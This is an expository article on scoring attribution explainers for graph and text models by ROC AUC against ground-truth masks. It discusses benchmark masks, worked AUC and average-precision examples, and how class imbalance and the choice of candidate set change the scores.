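# Scoring Feature and Edge Attributions by AUC Against Ground Truth, and the Effect of Class Imbalance

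## Attribution explanations and benchmarks with known important elements

An attribution scores each part of a model's input by how much it mattered to the model's output. The parts are pixels in a photograph, words in a film review, and atoms and bonds in a molecule. Researchers use attributions because a neural network computes its answer from a very large number of learned weights, and reading those weights does not explain why an input led to a particular answer. A method that produces attributions is called an explainer. Many explainers exist, and two of them can rank the same atoms quite differently, so people who build or use them need a way to tell which ones are good.

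Researchers commonly test explainers on cases where the important elements seem to be known beforehand. Benchmark designers label each element as important or unimportant, the explainer scores each element, and a statistic summarises how well the scores separate the two groups. The usual statistic is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen important element outranks a randomly chosen unimportant one.

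### Feature and edge attribution

For a model F and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), an attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) give this definition in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* and measure each contribution against a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information. Their baseline for molecules is an input with every atom feature set to zero.

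Explainers compute the scores in different ways. Gradient explainers take the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in that feature. Perturbation explainers remove or alter elements of the input and measure how much the output changes. Learned-mask explainers learn a weight between 0 and 1 for each element, keeping the weights small overall while preserving the model's prediction on the weighted input.

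Much of the work on grading attributions by AUC concerns graph neural networks. A graph consists of nodes joined in pairs by edges. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. A graph neural network holds a list of numbers for each node and updates it layer by layer. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks one layer into three steps. The network first computes a message for each pair of neighbouring nodes from their current numbers. It then combines the messages that arrive at each node, for instance by adding them. Finally, it merges the combined message with the node's own numbers to update them. After three layers, a node's numbers depend only on nodes and edges within three steps of it. The network can use a node's final numbers to classify that node, or pool the numbers of all nodes to classify the whole graph.

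Since messages travel along edges, an explainer can score edges as well as nodes or their features. These edge scores are called edge attributions. GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced, learns a separate edge mask for each prediction. Its successor PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) presented in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trains one small network on many predictions and then uses it to score edges for new predictions.

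Some benchmarks label nodes while the explainer scores edges, so the evaluator has to convert edge scores to node scores. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) splits each edge's score equally between its two nodes, while *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) gives each node the sum of the scores on its edges. Both rules rank nodes in the same order, and with positive scores both tend to favour nodes with many edges.

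### How benchmarks get their ground-truth masks

A ground-truth mask labels each element 1 if the benchmark counts it as important and 0 if not. Elements labelled 1 are positives, and those labelled 0 are negatives. Together they form the candidate set, and the share of positives in it is the prevalence. An instance is one explained case, such as a molecule or a node with its neighbourhood.

In synthetic benchmarks, researchers plant the important elements. They generate a random graph, attach many copies of a small subgraph, or motif, and let the motif determine the labels that a model must learn. The best-known example is BA-Shapes, which Ying and colleagues built to test GNNExplainer. They started with a 300-node Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph in which a few nodes have very many neighbours. They attached 80 "houses" to randomly chosen nodes of this graph. Each house is a square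 with a triangle on top, with five nodes and six edges. They also added random edges as noise, one for every ten nodes. *GCExplainer* (2021) puts the number at 70. The final graph has 700 nodes, which the model must sort into four classes: top of a house, middle of a house, bottom of a house, and not in a house. The nodes have no features, so the model can distinguish the classes only by the pattern of edges.

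For a node in a house, the mask labels the house's edges 1 and all other edges 0. The share of positives depends on which edges are scored. Luo and colleagues list 4,110 edges for the whole graph. That figure probably counts each edge once in each direction, because the same table gives 30-atom molecules an average of 62 bonds, about twice what such molecules have. If so, the houses contain 480 of about 2,050 edges, a little under a quarter. An explanation of a single node, however, covers only the six house edges and any other edges within the network's receptive field.

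Even with a planted motif, someone has to decide what counts as the explanation. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats the house as the expected explanation for all four classes, which is an odd choice for the class of nodes that belong to no house. Among other synthetic datasets, Tree-Cycles attaches six-node rings to a binary tree, and each graph in BA-2motifs contains either a house or a five-node ring, which determines the class of the whole graph.

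Ground-truth masks can be made for some real molecules because chemists know which group of atoms causes certain properties. MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules, records whether each one causes mutations in a bacterium. Carbon rings that carry an NO₂ or NH₂ group are known to be mutagenic. Luo and colleagues mark only the NO₂ and NH₂ groups, because carbon rings also occur in harmless molecules, and they leave non-mutagenic molecules out of the test because those have no motif to mark. But Ying and colleagues count the carbon ring among the structures their explainer "correctly identifies". Whether an explainer gains or loses credit for highlighting the ring therefore depends on which of these definitions is used.

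The labels in MUTAG come from laboratory measurements, and Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) point out in *B-XAIC Dataset* that such labels may depend on subtler factors than the known groups. Benchmark makers can avoid this problem by writing a rule first and using it to label the molecules. McCloskey and colleagues wrote 16 rules from ten functional groups, such as "naphthalene and no primary amine", and applied them to molecules from a public database. In one worked example, the rule requires a phenyl group, a ring of six carbon atoms, so those six atoms are labelled 1 and all others 0. The explainer gave the ring atoms scores between 0.07 and 0.29, and the highest score among the other atoms was 0.03, so every positive ranked above every negative.

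Most rules are more complicated. Where a rule requires a group to be absent, McCloskey and colleagues reverse the sign of the scores before comparing them with the mask, since an atom that counts against the label should score low. Where a rule accepts either of two groups, or a molecule contains several copies of one, they compare the scores with every valid mask and keep the best result. This avoids penalizing an explainer for highlighting one of two equally good answers, but it also gives a poor explainer more than one chance to score well.

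Proszewska and colleagues apply simple rules on a larger scale, to 50,000 drug-like molecules and seven tasks. The tasks range from spotting a boron atom to deciding whether a molecule has more than four rings, and the size of the mask changes with them. In molecules that contain boron, about 4% of the atoms are positive; in the ring-counting task the figure is 64%. A molecule without boron has a mask with no positives at all. Functional-group masks on the older benchmarks are mostly small. *NICE* (2026) reports the average share of bonds that the mask marks in four of them:

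| Benchmark | Marked structure | Share of bonds marked |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene | benzene ring | 13.2% |
| Mutagenicity | NO₂ and NH₂ groups | 3.8% |
| Fluoride | fluorine atom and C=O group | 2.7% |
| Alkane | alkane chain and C=O group | 1.5% |

Text benchmarks rely on people to mark the important elements. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathers seven datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support a label, such as the phrases that make a film review positive. They marked whole sentences in most of the datasets and shorter spans in the film reviews. The annotators' instructions also affect the mask. One dataset consists of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Annotators had to highlight at least one word in each sentence of a contradictory pair, but in a neutral pair they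 could highlight words only in the second sentence.

Annotators do not fully agree, either. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found averages from 0.62 to 0.85 across six of the datasets. Annotators also often stop once they have marked enough evidence to justify the label. The evidence they skipped then counts as negative, and an explainer that finds it is penalized. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected a second, exhaustive set of marks on test documents for some of the datasets.

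### Faithfulness and plausibility

A good match between an explanation and a benchmark's mask can mean that the explanation is faithful or that it is plausible, however the mask was made. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. On a benchmark, plausibility is how well the explanation matches what people, or the makers of the data, regard as the reason.

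An experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explainer LIME, shows that a faithful explanation can be implausible. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal. An explanation that highlights the snow is faithful to this classifier but implausible as a reason for calling an animal a wolf. It would score badly against a ground-truth mask drawn around the animal, while an explainer that ignored the classifier and outlined the animal would score perfectly.

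Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided gold labels. They argue that such labels express what the model should do, while an explainer must also account for wrong predictions. DeYoung and colleagues accept that, in their own data, agreement with annotators measures plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on the marked words. They score faithfulness separately, by deleting words and measuring how the prediction changes.

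Masks based on planted motifs or chemical rules don't depend on an annotator's opinion, and they record what determines the label. Proszewska and colleagues argue that where explicit rules generate the labels, plausibility and faithfulness should coincide once the correct rule is recovered. The argument is sound, but a trained model may not meet that condition, because it may get the label right by some other route. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, note that several different rationales can yield the same correct labels, and that a network may have learned only one of them or something else entirely. Matuszek and colleagues list the model's use of the intended motif as an assumption behind this style of evaluation. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, question that assumption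 for BA-Shapes, where part of a house can be enough for a correct prediction.

The condition is unnecessary if the mask comes from the model instead of the data. The LIME experiments included a small test of this kind, with logistic regressions and decision trees that could use at most ten words for any one review. The researchers read those words from the models and checked how many each explainer recovered. LIME recovered more than 90%. Few models are simple enough to read this way, so most benchmarks use a mask from the data.

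### Three quantities called AUC

Ying and colleagues treated the comparison with the mask as a classification problem, in which each edge is a case, the mask supplies its true label, and the explainer's score is the prediction. Luo and colleagues kept this setup and named AUC as the measure. Two other quantities called AUC appear in the same papers, but they measure different things.

The AUC of the model's own predictions is computed over whole instances, without an explainer. It is the chance that the model gives a molecule with the property a higher output than a molecule without it. McCloskey and colleagues report this alongside the AUC for explanations, which they call "attribution-AUC". The two can differ widely. For the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", one of their networks had a model AUC of 0.995 and an attribution-AUC of 0.7, so it ranked the molecules almost perfectly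 while the explainer's scores matched the mask only moderately well.

Another measure, the area under a deletion or insertion curve, needs no ground-truth mask. For deletion, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, remove pixels step by step, starting with the explainer's highest-scoring ones, and plot the model's probability for its predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. If the explainer found the pixels that the model depends on, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. For insertion, they start from a blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, use a variant of the insertion curve that tracks the log-likelihood of the correct label as they add more of the top-scoring features. This log-likelihood is never above zero, so the area under their curve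 is not on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two different metrics are called AUC, so a value reported without context can mislead. An AUC of 0.1 is usually a good result on a deletion curve, but against a ground-truth mask it means that an unimportant element outranks an important one nine times in ten.

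## How AUC scores a ranking of edges or features

The AUC of an explanation has two standard definitions, one as an area and one as a share of pairs, and they always give the same number.

### Two definitions of the same number

Suppose an evaluator picks a threshold and flags every element that scores at or above it. The true-positive rate is the share of positives that get flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that do. With a very high threshold both rates are 0, and they climb to 1 as the threshold falls. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for all thresholds, and the AUC is the area under that curve. *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features* computes AUC this way for molecules, with atoms as the elements and known toxic substructures as the mask. As *Integrating Explainability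 into Graph Neural Network Models* explains, an AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means random guessing.

The other definition needs no curve. The evaluator pairs every positive with every negative and counts the pairs in which the positive has the higher score. With P positives and N negatives,

AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (P × N).

For example, an explainer might rank the 20 edges of a graph and place the four important ones at ranks 1, 2, 5 and 9. There are 4 × 16 = 64 pairs of one important and one unimportant edge. The edges at ranks 1 and 2 outrank all 16 unimportant edges. The edge at rank 5 has two unimportant edges above it, and the edge at rank 9 has five. Seven pairs are in the wrong order and 57 are in the right order, so the AUC is 57/64, or about 0.89.

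The curve for the same ranking rises at each important edge and moves right at each unimportant one:

| Ranks | Edges | True-positive rate afterwards | False-positive rate afterwards | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | important | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–4 | unimportant | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 5 | important | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 6–8 | unimportant | 0.75 | 0.313 | 0.141 |
| 9 | important | 1 | 0.313 | 0 |
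| 10–20 | unimportant | 1 | 1 | 0.688 |

The areas again add up to 0.89 because the two calculations are equivalent. Each unimportant edge moves the curve 1/16 to the right, at a height equal to the share of important edges that outrank it. The strip under that step therefore has an area of 1/64 for every important edge above the unimportant one. Summing the strips counts the correctly ordered pairs and divides by 64. Where an important edge and an unimportant edge tie, the curve runs diagonally across their rectangle and leaves half of it underneath, so a tied pair counts as one half.

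Hadfield, Scantlebury and Deane (2023), in *Exploring the ability of machine learning-based virtual screening models*, define an "Attribution AUC" using swaps between adjacent atoms in the ranking. They count the swaps needed to bring all the important atoms to the top, divide by the number needed in the worst case, and subtract the result from 1. This is equivalent to counting pairs, because each necessary swap corrects exactly one misordered pair. The 20-edge example needs 7 swaps out of a possible 64.

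Other statistics score the same ranking lower. Its average precision (AP), the mean of the precision at each important edge's rank, is the average of 1/1, 2/2, 3/5 and 4/9, or 0.76. Its precision among the top four edges is only 0.5, meaning half of them are wrong. A reader who sees an AUC of 0.89 could easily expect fewer errors at the top of the list.

Both definitions divide by the number of positives and the number of negatives, so AUC is undefined for an instance with no positives or no negatives. *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction* notes one such case, a compound whose atoms all belong to the mask.

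### How AUC became the usual measure

Researchers began using AUC to score explanations for molecules and for synthetic graphs at about the same time. In 2018, when researchers typically studied attributions by looking at heatmaps, McCloskey and colleagues proposed an attribution-AUC for molecules. They computed it separately for each molecule with a standard software routine and averaged the results.

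Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues reused those molecules in a larger benchmark in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), where they used AUC to measure "attribution accuracy". They tried 195 model configurations for each combination of network type, explainer and task, and kept the 10% that predicted best. The two highest-scoring explainers were class activation mapping, which weights the activations of the network's last layer, and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. As controls, they scored random attributions and attributions from untrained networks, and neither scored well.

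AUC needs a ground-truth mask with only two values. In one of the benchmark's tasks, predicting a solubility measure, every atom contributes a different amount, so Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, instead. *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021) used AUC for the yes-or-no tasks and Pearson correlation for this one.

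For edges, later researchers followed the PGExplainer experiments, in which Luo and colleagues compared several explainers by AUC:

| Explainer | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | BA-2motifs | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss for each edge | 0.882 | 0.905 | 0.717 | 0.783 |
| Attention weights | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.674 | 0.765 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.742 | 0.727 |
| PGExplainer | 0.963 | 0.987 | 0.926 | 0.873 |

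Luo and colleagues express the gains as percentages of the older AUC, which is a poor scale for a measure on which random rankings average 0.5. They report that PGExplainer improved on GNNExplainer by 4.1% on BA-Shapes and 24.7% on BA-2motifs. The share of misordered pairs fell by about half on BA-Shapes, from 7.5% to 3.7%, and from about 26% to 7% on BA-2motifs.

Later researchers could not always reproduce these figures. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduced GSAT, a network that learns to predict and to score its edges at the same time. The paper computed AUC the same way but ran the older explainers on ten separately trained networks instead of one selected network. PGExplainer's AUC on MUTAG fell from 0.873 to 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between runs, while GSAT reached 0.996. The mask and formula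 were the same, so the 0.26 drop in PGExplainer's AUC came from the choice of trained network.

Miao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection*, applied the measure to point clouds, which are sets of points in space such as the atoms of a molecule or the hits in a particle detector. Their method, LRI, adds random noise to the points during training and learns which points cannot be disturbed without harming the network's predictions. They reported both AUC and precision among the top few points. AUC was still the usual measure of explanation accuracy in papers from 2026.

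Some researchers also tune explainers on AUC. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues chose SmoothGrad's noise level by AUC on their benzene task, and the GSAT experiments used validation AUC to set GNNExplainer's learning rate and size penalty. Someone who explains a model in practice has no mask to tune on, as the LRI paper points out, so an AUC obtained this way is somewhat optimistic.

### What AUC leaves out

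AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling the scores, taking their logarithms or compressing them all into the range 0.98 to 0.99 leaves the AUC unchanged, as long as no two elements switch order and no new ties appear. An explainer that scores important edges far above unimportant ones therefore gets the same AUC as one that scores them only slightly higher, if both rank the edges in the same order.

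AUC also does not depend on calibration. GSAT gives each edge a probability of staying in the graph, and training pulls that probability towards a preset value, 0.7 by default, unless the edge helps the prediction. A score of 0.7 therefore marks an unimportant edge, although most people would read it as fairly important. This does not affect the AUC, because the important edges still score higher.

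AUC also doesn't depend on how large an explanation is. Someone who wants to see the important subgraph must cut the ranking somewhere, and AUC doesn't help them choose where. In the 20-edge example, the list must be nine edges long to include all four important edges. Luo and colleagues drew their example explanations by taking as many top edges as the motif contains, or ten for MUTAG, but on an unfamiliar graph nobody knows how many edges the motif contains.

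A misordered pair also lowers AUC by the same amount wherever in the ranking it occurs. Positives at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 11 give seven misordered pairs, as do positives at ranks 2, 4, 5 and 6, so both rankings have an AUC of 0.89. The first begins with three correct edges and has an AP of 0.84, while the second begins with an incorrect edge and has an AP of 0.57.

In PLBind, one of the tasks used to test LRI, a network predicts whether a small molecule binds strongly to a protein, and the mask marks the amino acids at the binding site. With EGNN, one of the three network types, a version of LRI had an AUC of 0.503, no better than chance. Yet 73% of its top 20 amino acids were in the mask, against 45% for a random choice, so the rest of the ranking must have been bad enough to cancel out the good top. Miao and colleagues suggest that only part of the binding site matters for the prediction.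 That would explain low AUCs on this task, because the marked amino acids that the network ignores end up far down the list. AUC would be a poor measure for a chemist who wants 20 candidates to examine.

### Ties, signs and conversions

Two evaluators can take the same explanation and the same mask and still get different AUCs, because they prepare the scores differently.

An explainer that gives every element the same score ties every pair, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. In the LRI results, the PointMask method probably gave constant scores on PLBind with EGNN. Its AUC was 50.00% with a standard deviation of 0.00 over five runs, and its precision did not vary either. Five random rankings would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places.

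Partial ties are more common. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, describes a chemistry network in which several atoms of one molecule received identical attributions although their neighbours differed. This happened because the network treated atoms of the same type alike if they had the same numbers and kinds of bonds. If the mask includes only some of these atoms, no explainer that correctly reports the network's behaviour can separate them from the others.

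Explainers that return a subgraph instead of scores produce the most ties. *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) leaves such methods out of its AUC comparison for this reason. An evaluator could still score the chosen elements 1 and the rest 0, but the AUC would be the average of the share of positives inside the subgraph and the share of negatives outside it. If the explainer in the 20-edge example returned only its top four edges, it would include half of the positives and exclude 14 of the 16 negatives, for an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.89 for the full ranking. Comparing a subgraph method with a scoring method by AUC therefore penalizes the subgraph method for its output format.

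If a program breaks ties by storage order, an explanation that gives every edge the same score gets an AUC of 1 when the motif's edges come first in the file. Counting swaps in a sorted table, as Hadfield and colleagues do, carries this risk unless the program handles ties explicitly.

Many explainers give negative scores to elements that count against a prediction. The sign's meaning depends on which class the scores refer to. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), words such as "painful" and "mess" get positive scores when the model predicts negative sentiment, because they support that prediction. In a two-class model, scoring the opposite class usually flips every sign and turns an AUC of 0.9 into 0.1.

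Some evaluators take the absolute values of the scores so that strong evidence ranks high whether it is for or against the class. This can change the AUC considerably. Suppose the last edge in the 20-edge example is unimportant but has the largest negative score. Taking absolute values moves it to first place, above all four important edges, and the AUC drops from 0.89 to 0.83. If the mask had marked that edge as important because it is evidence against the class, taking absolute values would have raised the AUC.

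Keeping the signs and computing two AUCs avoids the choice. For a rule that requires one group of atoms and forbids another, McCloskey and colleagues average the AUC for the required group with the AUC for the forbidden group, computed with the scores' signs reversed. *Structure-Aware Compound-Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* (2025) similarly computes separate AUCs for atoms that raise a compound's activity and atoms that lower it.

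Even rescaling the scores can reverse their ranking. McCloskey and colleagues normalize each molecule's scores to sum to 1. With integrated gradients, the raw scores sum to the model's output for the molecule minus its output for the baseline. If the molecule's output is lower than the baseline's, this sum is negative, and dividing by it flips the signs of the scores.

Graph software often stores an undirected edge as two directed ones. If both copies have the same score and label, the AUC does not change, because each pair of a ground-truth edge and a non-ground-truth edge becomes four pairs with the same scores. But PGExplainer can give the two copies different scores, because it computes an edge's score from the concatenated embeddings of its two nodes, and swapping the nodes can change the result.

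Suppose the two directed copies of an important edge score 0.9 and 0.1, and both copies of an unimportant edge score 0.4. The AUC over the four directed edges is 0.5. If the evaluator first merges the copies by averaging, the important edge scores 0.5, the unimportant edge scores 0.4, and the AUC is 1. If the evaluator keeps the smaller score instead, the AUC is 0. A related mistake is to label only one direction of each motif edge. The other direction then counts as a negative with a high score, and in a graph with 4 important edges out of 20, even a perfect explainer would get at most 0.94.

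To get node scores from edge scores, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues split each edge's score equally between its two nodes, as BAGEL does. This rule favors nodes with many edges, which can reverse a correct ranking. For example, a node outside the motif might have six edges that score 0.2 each, while a node inside it has two edges that score 0.5 each. Even if every motif edge outranks every other edge, the outside node gets a score of 0.6 and the motif node only 0.5. This could realistically happen in benchmarks built on Barabási–Albert graphs. Averaging the scores of a node's edges would avoid the problem.

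Evaluators can also choose how to convert node scores into edge scores. Luo and colleagues averaged the scores of an edge's two nodes for one baseline, while GSAT multiplies them on some datasets, including MUTAG. An edge between nodes with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 ranks above an edge between two nodes with scores of 0.4 under averaging (0.5 to 0.4), but below it under multiplication (0.09 to 0.16). The difference matters most for the edge that attaches a motif to the rest of the graph, because it joins an important node to an unimportant one.

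### AUC below one half

An explainer that finds nothing gets an AUC of about 0.5, though people often read a very low AUC as a sign of this. To get far below 0.5 over many instances, an explainer has to rank unimportant elements above important ones consistently, which requires some information about which is which. Reversing the ranking turns an AUC of A into 1 − A.

In the LRI experiments, for example, the SynMol dataset contains molecules with a synthetic property that depends on two groups of atoms, and the mask marks about 7 of 22 atoms on average. BernMask, an adaptation of GNNExplainer that learns a weight for each atom, had an AUC of 0.25 on SynMol with a network called Point Transformer. Of its top five atoms, 7% were in the mask, compared with 31% for a random choice. A random ranking of one such molecule would score 0.25 or lower roughly 3% of the time, but chance cannot explain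 an average of 0.25 over a test set, with a standard deviation of only 0.035 between five runs.

Miao and colleagues remark only that BernMask seems to fail on this dataset. That is a fair judgment of its usefulness, since a chemist who trusted its top atoms would do worse than by guessing. But reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.75, higher than the 0.72 of PointMask, which does moderately well in the same table.

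The cause of BernMask's inverted ranking is unclear, but it seems to be the combination of explainer, trained network and data. A simple sign error in the code for Point Transformer is unlikely, because BernMask reached an AUC of 0.77 with that network type on ActsTrack, a particle-physics dataset. On Tau3Mu, another particle-physics dataset, the ranking was inverted again, with an AUC of 0.30. The SynMol mask alone doesn't explain the inversion either, since BernMask had AUCs of 0.50 and 0.60 on SynMol with the other two networks.

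Reversing a ranking with an AUC of 0.25 gives one with an AUC of 0.75. This is legitimate only if the reason for it doesn't depend on the test masks, for example if the scores refer to the wrong class. An evaluator who picks the direction after looking at the mask lifts every explainer to at least 0.5, including a random one.

Averages over runs can hide inversions as well. BernMask-P, which adapts PGExplainer in the same way, had a mean AUC of 0.71 on SynMol with the DGCNN network, with a standard deviation of 0.40 over five runs. Five values between 0.5 and 1 with that mean could not have a standard deviation above 0.28, so at least one run must have scored below 0.5. The mean therefore combines trained explainers that ranked the atoms well with at least one that ranked them backwards.

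## What class imbalance does to ROC AUC and to average precision

AUC's reliability depends on how easily the explainer can rank the negatives below the positives, not on how rare the positives are. Ground-truth masks often mark only a small part of an instance. Many researchers distrust AUC when positives are this rare, and it does go wrong in some of these cases.

### Three kinds of imbalance

"Class imbalance" can mean three things in an attribution benchmark. Important elements can be a small share of each instance, which is what prevalence measures. Few instances may contain any important elements. The classes that the model predicts can also differ in size. One of these says little about the others, as the seven tasks in the B-XAIC benchmark of Proszewska and colleagues make clear:

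| Does the molecule contain ... | Molecules with the answer "yes" | Molecules with no important elements | Atoms marked, where a mask exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| a boron atom | 2.2% | 97.8% | 4.1% |
| a phosphorus atom | 12.8% | 86.7% | 4.4% |
| a halogen atom | 56.5% | 44.1% | 6.1% |
| an indole (two fused rings) | 36.9% | 63.3% | 31.3% |
| a pattern that disturbs drug screens | 32.9% | 67.1% | 34.1% |
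| more than four rings | 30.1% | 1.5% | 64.0% |
| a ring of more than six atoms | 5.5% | 1.4% | 50.2% |

The halogen task has nearly equal prediction classes but marks only 6% of the atoms. In the large-ring task, by contrast, only one molecule in 18 has a large ring, but almost every molecule has a mask, and the average mask covers half the atoms.

Unequal prediction classes distort measures of the model's performance. For example, a classifier that always predicts "no boron" is right for 97.8% of the molecules. An explanation's AUC doesn't use these classes, because it compares elements within an instance. Instances with no important elements have no AUC of their own, and their effect depends on how the evaluator groups instances. People who criticise AUC for explanations because of imbalance usually mean prevalence, the share of elements that are important.

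Prevalence is not always low. In the four datasets that Miao and colleagues built to test LRI, about 21% of the points are important in ActsTrack, 30% in SynMol, 33% in Tau3Mu and 39% in PLBind, as calculated from the average counts.

Plain accuracy is misleading when prevalence is low. *Zorro* (2021) gives the example of a house motif whose five nodes sit among about 100 others. An explainer that selects nothing classifies about 95% of those nodes correctly, so the paper's experiments also report precision. ROC AUC doesn't have this flaw, because an explainer that gives every node the same score gets 0.5 at any prevalence.

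### Easy negatives raise AUC, and prevalence alone does not

Suppose a graph has 100 edges, of which six are important, and an explainer places those six at ranks 11 to 16, so none of its top six edges is important. Ten of the 94 unimportant edges outrank each important one, so the AUC is 1 − 10/94, or 0.894. The AP is the average of 1/11, 2/12, 3/13, 4/14, 5/15 and 6/16, which is 0.247.

Important edges can become rarer in two ways. First, the graph might gain 900 distant edges that the explainer ranks below everything else. The top of the ranking stays the same, and so does the AP, but the AUC rises to 0.990 because only ten of the 994 unimportant edges now outrank the important ones. Second, the graph might have ten times as many unimportant edges with the same spread of scores. In that case, 100 of the 940 unimportant edges outrank the important ones, so the AUC stays at 0.894, but the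 AP falls sharply.

| Graph | Prevalence | Unimportant edges above each important one | AUC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edges | 6% | 10 | 0.894 | 0.247 |
| 900 distant edges added at the bottom | 0.6% | 10 | 0.990 | 0.247 |
| Ten times the unimportant edges, same spread of scores | 0.6% | 100 | 0.894 | 0.034 |

The two larger graphs have the same prevalence to one decimal place, but their AUCs are 0.990 and 0.894. So prevalence alone does not change AUC, but easy negatives raise it. By contrast, AP is unaffected by negatives that rank below every positive, and it falls when negatives are added throughout the ranking.

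Multiplying 1 − AUC by the number of unimportant elements gives the average number of them that outrank an important element. With 50 unimportant atoms, an AUC of 0.99 means that an average of 0.5 of them outrank an important atom. With 1,000 unimportant edges, the same AUC gives an average of ten, which is enough to fill the whole list a person would read.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. They drew the scores of each class from a fixed distribution. Over 1,000 repetitions, each classifier's median ROC AUC stayed the same at all three prevalences, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically.

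Richardson and colleagues then used a real model that predicts which amino acids of an antibody bind to its target. Adding negatives at random changed the precision-recall area but not the ROC AUC. Adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised the ROC AUC and left the precision-recall area unchanged. They argue that earlier studies that found ROC AUC "inflated" by imbalance had made their datasets more imbalanced by adding easy cases.

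### The candidate set

Easy negatives are common when an explainer explains the classification of a single node in a large graph. A three-layer network cannot use edges outside the node's receptive field, so a sensible explainer gives those edges a score of zero. If it gives positive scores to the edges inside, every edge outside ranks below them. The evaluator then has to decide whether to include only the edges in the receptive field or every edge in the graph.

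Whether the AUC is computed over the receptive field or the whole graph can affect it more than the quality of the explanation does. BA-Shapes has roughly 2,050 edges. Suppose a house node's receptive field contains 60 of them, including the six edges of its house, and an explainer ranks those 60 at random and all other edges below them. Within the receptive field, the AUC is about 0.5. Over the whole graph, about 27 of the 2,044 unimportant edges outrank a typical house edge, so the AUC is 0.987. A better explainer, with an AUC of 0.7 inside the receptive field, gets 0.992 over the whole graph. Nearly all of that score comes from ranking the edges outside the receptive field last, and the number of layers in the network determines which edges those are.

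As long as the extra negatives rank below every positive, the two values are related by

AUC (whole graph) = 1 − (1 − AUC (receptive field)) × N (receptive field) / N (whole graph),

where N is the number of negatives. A reader who knows both counts can convert one value into the other. Without them, an AUC of 0.987 could come from an excellent explainer or from a random one, so every reported AUC needs a statement of which elements the evaluator included and how many there were. The receptive field is the better default, since a random ranking of it scores 0.5.

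An AP score is also hard to interpret without the ratio of positives to negatives, because AP changes with that ratio. *Link Prediction without Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Silva and colleagues, 2023) studies models that predict missing edges, a task in which almost all pairs of nodes are negatives. Evaluators often save time by testing on all the true edges and an equally large random sample of the negatives. In the paper's example, a graph has 100,000 edges and 99.9 million unconnected pairs, and a bad model ranks a million of those pairs above every true edge. Its AUC is 0.99. Its AP is 0.95 on the balanced sample but would be about 0.05 over all pairs.

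Balancing a ground-truth mask in this way would give similar results. In the 100-edge graph, the explanation's ten highest-ranked edges are all unimportant, but a random sample of six unimportant edges includes none of those ten about half the time. When that happens, the explanation gets a perfect AP of 1 on the balanced sample.

### GNNExplainer's scores on BA-Shapes

Himmelhuber and colleagues measured how far the two kinds of score diverge on the standard benchmarks. They ran GNNExplainer on a three-layer network, compared its edge scores with the motifs, and reported the ROC AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), and recall, the share of motif edges among the top six or top 20:

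| Node explained | ROC AUC | PR AUC | Recall in top 6 | Recall in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Shoulder of a house | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom of a house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Node in a cycle (Tree-Cycles) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

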